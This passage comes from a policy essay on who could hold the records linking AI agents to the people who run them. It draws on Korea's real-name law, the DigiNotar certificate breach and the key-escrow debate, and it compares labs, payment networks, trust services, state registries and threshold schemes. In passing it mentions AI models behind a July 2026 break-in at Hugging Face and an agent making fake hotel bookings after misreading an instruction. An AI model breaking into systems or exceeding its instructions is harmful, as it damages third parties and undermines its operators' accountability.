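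The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5* (2023), an English translation of the ruling that ended the scheme, gives the details. Credit-rating agencies did most of the checking by matching a name with a resident registration number (the national ID number), a mobile number or a payment card. The rule covered 35 websites in 2007 and 153 in 2009, after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users. Sites had to keep the identity data until six months after a post came down, which meant keeping it indefinitely if nobody deleted the post.

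In July 2011 hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran the web portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. AP's *SKorea* (2011) reported the theft of personal data on about 35 million people, including their national ID numbers. According to The Korea Times (2024), 35 million was the two sites' combined number of users, and the regulator did not yet know how many of them the theft affected. The company had encoded the ID numbers and passwords. Inside Privacy's *South Korea Plans to End Requirements for Internet Users* argues that the real-name law made the breach worse. It probably did, but it is hard to tell by how much. The regulator didn't count social networks as public boards, so Cyworld may have collected some of its data for reasons other than the law.

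The court struck the rule down unanimously in August 2012. The research the regulator submitted gave no evidence that defamatory or insulting posts had fallen significantly. Anyone who posted with another person's name and number would still be hard to trace. Users could move to foreign sites, and people without a resident registration number, such as foreigners and many Koreans abroad, could not post at all. The court also saw a significant risk that data handed to the police would serve purposes other than the one it was collected for.

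A separate linking party would avoid one of these failures, because well over a hundred websites would no longer hold the identity data, but it would not stop people from using borrowed identities. The missing deterrent effect also suggests that traceability alone may not stop bad behaviour, although people who insult each other online may respond differently from people who book hotel rooms.

The Korean court objected mainly to the burden on anonymous speech. Its later rulings vary with the setting. In *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021), it rejected real-name checks for political comments on news sites. In December 2022 it upheld identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, by five votes to four, as Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. The objection about anonymous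 speech applies directly to an agent that posts opinions for its user, but mostly not to one that holds reservations for 400 hotel rooms.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch trust service provider, the kind of body that vouches for the gambler's age in Pope and Goodell's example. It began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries, and issued certificates for websites and Dutch government services, as well as "qualified" certificates for electronic signatures with the same legal force as handwritten ones. With this background, it looked as fit as any private company to be a linking party.

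Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report of the investigation, reconstructs how an intruder took it over in 2011:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder breaks into DigiNotar's public web servers |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the part of the network that holds the certificate servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificate |
| 19 July | DigiNotar detects the breach, then revokes the false certificates it knows about |
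| 28 August | Details of a false certificate for Google's websites appear in public |
| 30 August | DigiNotar asks Fox-IT to investigate |

DigiNotar had believed since the end of July that it had contained the problem. Meanwhile, someone was using the Google certificate to intercept traffic from roughly 300,000 IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Fox-IT found that the intruder had compromised all eight certificate servers and issued at least 531 false certificates.

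Most of the logs were on those same servers, and the intruder had tampered with them. Fox-IT could therefore treat a suspicious entry as a clue, but couldn't conclude anything from the absence of one. Nobody could be sure which certificates were genuine. CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)* reports that all of them were eventually blacklisted and the company went bankrupt. The breach also disrupted Dutch e-government, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*.

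If the issuer behind 7731 failed like this, every hotel would have to turn away all the agents that issuer had vouched for, including those of honest users. Hotels would also find it harder to pursue old claims, because the issuer holds the names. A linking party that keeps its logs on the same machines as its unsealing key could not prove that it had never opened a link improperly. It should send a copy of each log entry to another party as soon as the entry is made.

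The servers could issue a certificate only while a smartcard had activated the matching key. The card for one set of certificates, used in retail card payments, reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion. If so, the intruder could not sign anything with that key, even with control of the server. This supports Kilian and Petrank's idea of keeping a linking party's hardware in a vault.

### The case against key escrow

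When DigiNotar lost control of certificates, browser makers could stop accepting them, but nobody can take back a leaked name. Security researchers drew a similar distinction in the 1990s, when the US government wanted trusted parties to keep copies of people's encryption keys so that the police could read their messages. The best-known plan was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a master key for the government.

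The classic objection comes from a 1997 paper by Abelson, Anderson and colleagues. Its second edition, *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (1998), points out that if a certificate issuer loses its key, the direct damage is forged certificates, whereas if an escrow agent loses its secrets, every user may be exposed. Any escrow system opens a path to the data that the user doesn't control. Insiders can abuse that path out of greed or under blackmail, and the collected keys are worth a great deal to a thief.

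On this account, splitting the keys doesn't remove these risks. It at least doubles the escrow agents' costs and creates a new weak point wherever the parts are recombined. The system would also have had to authenticate requests from more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies and answer them within two hours.

When officials revived the idea, many of the same experts replied in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They cited the breach at the US Office of Personnel Management, where many federal agencies lost sensitive data because they all relied on one insecure institution. They also thought jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle, since every government would want the same access and somebody would have to decide which ones deserved it.

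How far this applies to agents depends on the scheme's purpose. Abelson and colleagues trace much of the danger to government demands for secret access, universal use and speed. A hotel claiming €8,000 needs none of these. The scheme can notify the user, take weeks to answer, and cover large bookings but not price searches. Opening a pseudonym also reveals a name rather than the contents of messages, which a recovered key would expose.

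How quickly the linking party must respond matters most. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues wrote that security engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them between holders, but that the demand for rapid access made this impractical. A linking party that can take weeks to respond can do both. But if the EU's eight-hour deadline for urgent police orders applied to linking parties, the key would probably have to be kept readily accessible, and most of the 1990s critique would apply again.

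Two of the warnings hold at any speed. First, old secrets stay at risk for as long as the key exists, so someone who stole the key in 2036 could unseal values from 2026. The linking party could limit this by starting a new key each year and destroying the old one once the claims period has passed. Second, only the user should ever hold the user's signing key, and the two-layer scheme already follows this rule.

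### How defenders of divided escrow reply

He and colleagues defend the Chinese system, in which one agency knows the person and another knows the agent, against these objections. Their broadest reply is that some form of tracing is unavoidable. No major jurisdiction allows untraceable finance at scale, they argue, and a system in which nobody could trace an agent "does not provide accountability; it provides immunity". If so, the remaining choice is how to constrain the power to trace.

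That argument is persuasive for bank transfers but less so for hotel rooms, because a hotel can take the cost of any damage from a deposit even if it can't trace the agent.

They answer the concern about a concentrated target by saying that there is no single database to steal. That is true for a thief who breaks into one agency, but the authority that runs the traces becomes the weak point because it ends up holding both halves of every case it has pursued. Even so, a list of 1,000 traced people is much less valuable to a thief than a register of everyone.

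They claim only to have partly answered the objection about complexity, by dividing the work between institutions and adding no new cryptographic protocol. They concede that their design does not answer the argument about precedent, that once a state has built the machinery for tracing, it will find more uses for it. As safeguards, they propose an independent oversight body with real powers, tracing powers that expire unless renewed, and published totals, but all of these depend on the state whose power they are supposed to limit.

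### Who could hold the record

Six kinds of organisation could plausibly do the job. The ratings below are judgements based on what each one does today, not measurements.

| Condition | Model developer | Deployer | Delivery or payment network | Independent trust service | One state registry | Several holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Often just a payment card | Often just a payment card | Good for cardholders, poor for web visitors | Good | Good | As good as the issuer's |
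| Secrecy | Weak, since it also has the instructions | Weak, since it also has the bookings | Weak, since it sees activity at many services | Fair, if it keeps only the link | Weak, if one database holds everything | Good |
| No stake | Fails | Fails | Doubtful | Depends on who pays | Fails when the state is a party | Good, if owners differ |
| Sound decisions | Doubtful | Doubtful | Some experience with payment disputes | Untested | Cannot easily refuse the police | Hard to abuse, but slow |
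| Continuity | Good for large companies | Varies | Good | Fair | Good | Good, with a spare holder |
| Reach | Wide | Varies | Wide | Regional | Poor | Depends on the countries |

The model developer could act as the linking party most easily, since it already has an account for almost every agent that runs on its models. It also has the most awkward conflict of interest. For example, a hotel might ask who is behind agent 7731, and the developer would look in its own logs.

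If the user ordered the fake bookings, naming the user clears the lab. If the model misread a sensible instruction, the log is evidence against the lab, so the lab benefits if the log expires or if the hotel gets the user's name and sues the wrong person. If the travel company set a careless limit and pays the lab €1 million a year, the lab could lose a major customer by answering an €8,000 complaint honestly. The hotel sees only the lab's reply, so it can't tell which of these happened. A deployer has the same conflict of interest on a smaller scale.

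AI companies don't always give in to this temptation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were behind the July 2026 break-in. But Hugging Face had already gone to the police and published its findings, and a hotel with 400 empty rooms can't apply that kind of pressure. A lab could make itself easier to trust by sending an outside body a daily fingerprint of its logs. The fingerprint would expose any later change to the logs without revealing their contents, but it wouldn't expose anything the lab had never recorded.

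A lab also can't promise users that it alone will decide whether to keep or delete their data. In May 2025 a federal court in New York, hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered users with no connection to the case and lasted until that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers suing it 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Removing those details protects users less than it seems to, because models can now match nameless text to people.

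A linking party's suppliers could also expose its customers' identities. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken the names and email addresses of some of its API customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. According to OpenAI, the attacker got no chats, passwords or payment details. A similar leak would be much more serious for a linking party whose only secret is who its customers are.

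Delivery networks such as Cloudflare have the opposite bias from the labs. Websites pay them to block harmful traffic, so a network that also held users' names would be judging complaints from its own customers. A payment network is in a better position, because it serves both sides and card companies already settle disputes between shoppers and shops. But it would learn even more about what people buy, and it couldn't help with an agent that never pays for anything.

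An independent trust service has no part in the dispute, but its funding can bias its decisions. If hotels pay each time it reveals the user behind a pseudonym, it earns more by agreeing to their requests. If users pay for their credentials, it keeps more customers by refusing. Charging both sides a flat fee, whatever it decides, would remove most of this bias.

A state registry has excellent records and will probably outlast everyone else on the list. But it can't credibly refuse its own state's police, and it is unlikely to answer a foreign hotel.

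Splitting the link between a pseudonym and its user among several independent holders improves secrecy, but the accuracy of the identity check still depends on one issuer.

### What is different about agents

A person can be in only one queue at a time but can run thousands of agents. If somebody buys a straw principal's identity for €50 and links 1,000 agents to it, as the Chinese system allows, each agent costs 5 cents. The two-layer scheme gives all of one person's agents a single pseudonym at each hotel, but a limit of 20 reservations per hotel still allows that person 20,000 reservations across 1,000 hotels.

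More agents also mean more complaints, but that looks manageable. Suppose a linking party has a million users whose agents each make 100 bookings a year, and one booking in 10,000 leads to a complaint. That is 10,000 complaints a year, over five times the rate at which ICANN's pilot received requests for domain owners' names. If each took two hours to review, the work would take about a dozen full-time staff. At €50 an hour, it would cost €1 million a year, or €1 per user. The estimate assumes that complainants don't use their own agents to file claims in bulk, which they presumably would if filing were free.

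After registration, an agent's operator can also swap the model, rewrite the instructions or retrain the system. Chan and colleagues recommend a new system identifier after retraining because the behaviour may differ. These changes matter less for tracing, because the linking record connects a person to a key, and that connection stays correct however much the software changes. The record becomes wrong when someone else gains control of the key, for instance if the user sells the agent or a thief copies the key. A bank might notice that a customer has started to behave like someone else, but a linking party that sees nothing between registration and a complaint cannot. It would therefore have to ask users to confirm every few months that they still control their keys.

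Knowing who operates an agent also doesn't help much in predicting what it will do. Banks don't vouch for their customers' conduct either, but when a bank traces a payment, it usually finds the person who decided to make it. Opening 7731 may lead to someone who asked for one cheap room and didn't supervise the agent after that. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations against people without the money or expertise to defend themselves. Their concern is forged IDs, but a genuine ID can do the same harm if the hotel assumes the person it names is at fault.

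Users who run their own agents also need a cheap way to register. Chan and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates automatically. That would work for keys, but it would not produce a linking record, because someone still has to check who the person is. The check will also turn some honest people away. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their face scan can fail, face recognition is known to fail some demographic groups more than others, and anyone the scan rejects is shut out of every service that requires the credential. A person can usually appeal to a human at a bank branch, but He and colleagues could not specify what recourse the ministry's service offers.

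### User-held, state-held and threshold models

He and colleagues compare three ways to control the link between an agent and a person.

| Model | Who can reveal the identity | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-held, as in the EU's wallet | The user, one disclosure at a time | Resists an overreaching state | A user who did wrong can refuse |
| State-held, as in China | State bodies, under legal orders | Works without the user's cooperation and hides names from businesses | The state can compel every holder |
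| Threshold | Any k of n holders together | Mathematics blocks an opening without enough holders | Costly to run, and lawful openings fail if too few holders respond |

They add that a user can't sensibly approve each disclosure when an agent makes thousands of decisions. But a user could set a rule once, such as "prove my age, never my name", and let the software apply it.

Under the framework, the choice between the models depends on whom people have more reason to fear. If the greater threat is companies that would exploit their identities, the state should hold the link, because that keeps names away from businesses. If the greater threat is the state, users should hold it themselves. The answer can also depend on how serious the legal consequences of an agent's actions are and whether courts really constrain whoever does the tracing. Where courts don't, the framework's answer is "do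 not deploy escrow here", even if companies are the greater threat.

The rule about courts is the most useful part, though it could count against the Chinese system, which its authors built, and they decline to say whether China passes. Asking whom people fear works less well, because people in the same country fear different parties. Someone booking a family holiday may worry about data brokers, while a journalist meeting a source may worry about the police. A single national scheme has to choose which of these worries to address. A hotel could accommodate both people by accepting either a sealed identity or an anonymous credential with a larger deposit.

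The comparison also leaves out private linking parties. He and colleagues assume that states appoint the holders, which is likely for national infrastructure. But hotels and AI companies could set up a threshold scheme with holders in three countries and write its rules into a contract, so that no single government could order an opening.

He and colleagues argue that a country with strong courts must not honour tracing requests from a country without them unless the requests meet the first country's standard of due process. They make the testable prediction that the agent economy will split along that line, and note that no agreements yet exist for recognising agent identities across borders. A hotel on one side could not then trace an agent from the other, and would probably refuse it or ask for money up front, since deposits and insurance are easier to use across borders than identities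 are.

### Which conditions carry over

Trust in the identity check carries over best, because checking a passport is the same task whether the person wants a bank account or a credential for an agent. The check protects the hotel less than it protects a bank, since one borrowed identity can support many agents. Trust in continuity also carries over if a second organisation can take over the records when the first fails.

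Trust in the linking party's secrecy carries over only partly to AI agents. A bank knows every payment its customer makes, and customers accept that because they need a bank. A linking party for agents should know much less. It should keep its key offline and keep no record of which services the agent visits. Model developers and deployers can't easily meet that standard, because running the agent lets them see which services it visits.

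AI developers also have a stake in the outcome, and promising good conduct doesn't change that. They can supply evidence, but someone else should decide whether to disclose the user's name. People's trust in banks offers little reassurance about such decisions, because banks mostly leave them to courts and regulators. A linking party should do the same, though this won't work between countries that don't accept each other's legal orders.

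The argument from banks therefore supports only a limited version of its conclusion. In a country where courts can refuse the police, an independent, supervised body could reasonably hold the names of people who run their own agents, if it reveals who is behind a pseudonym only after a judge approves. Company-run agents that sign in the company's name would rarely need such a body.
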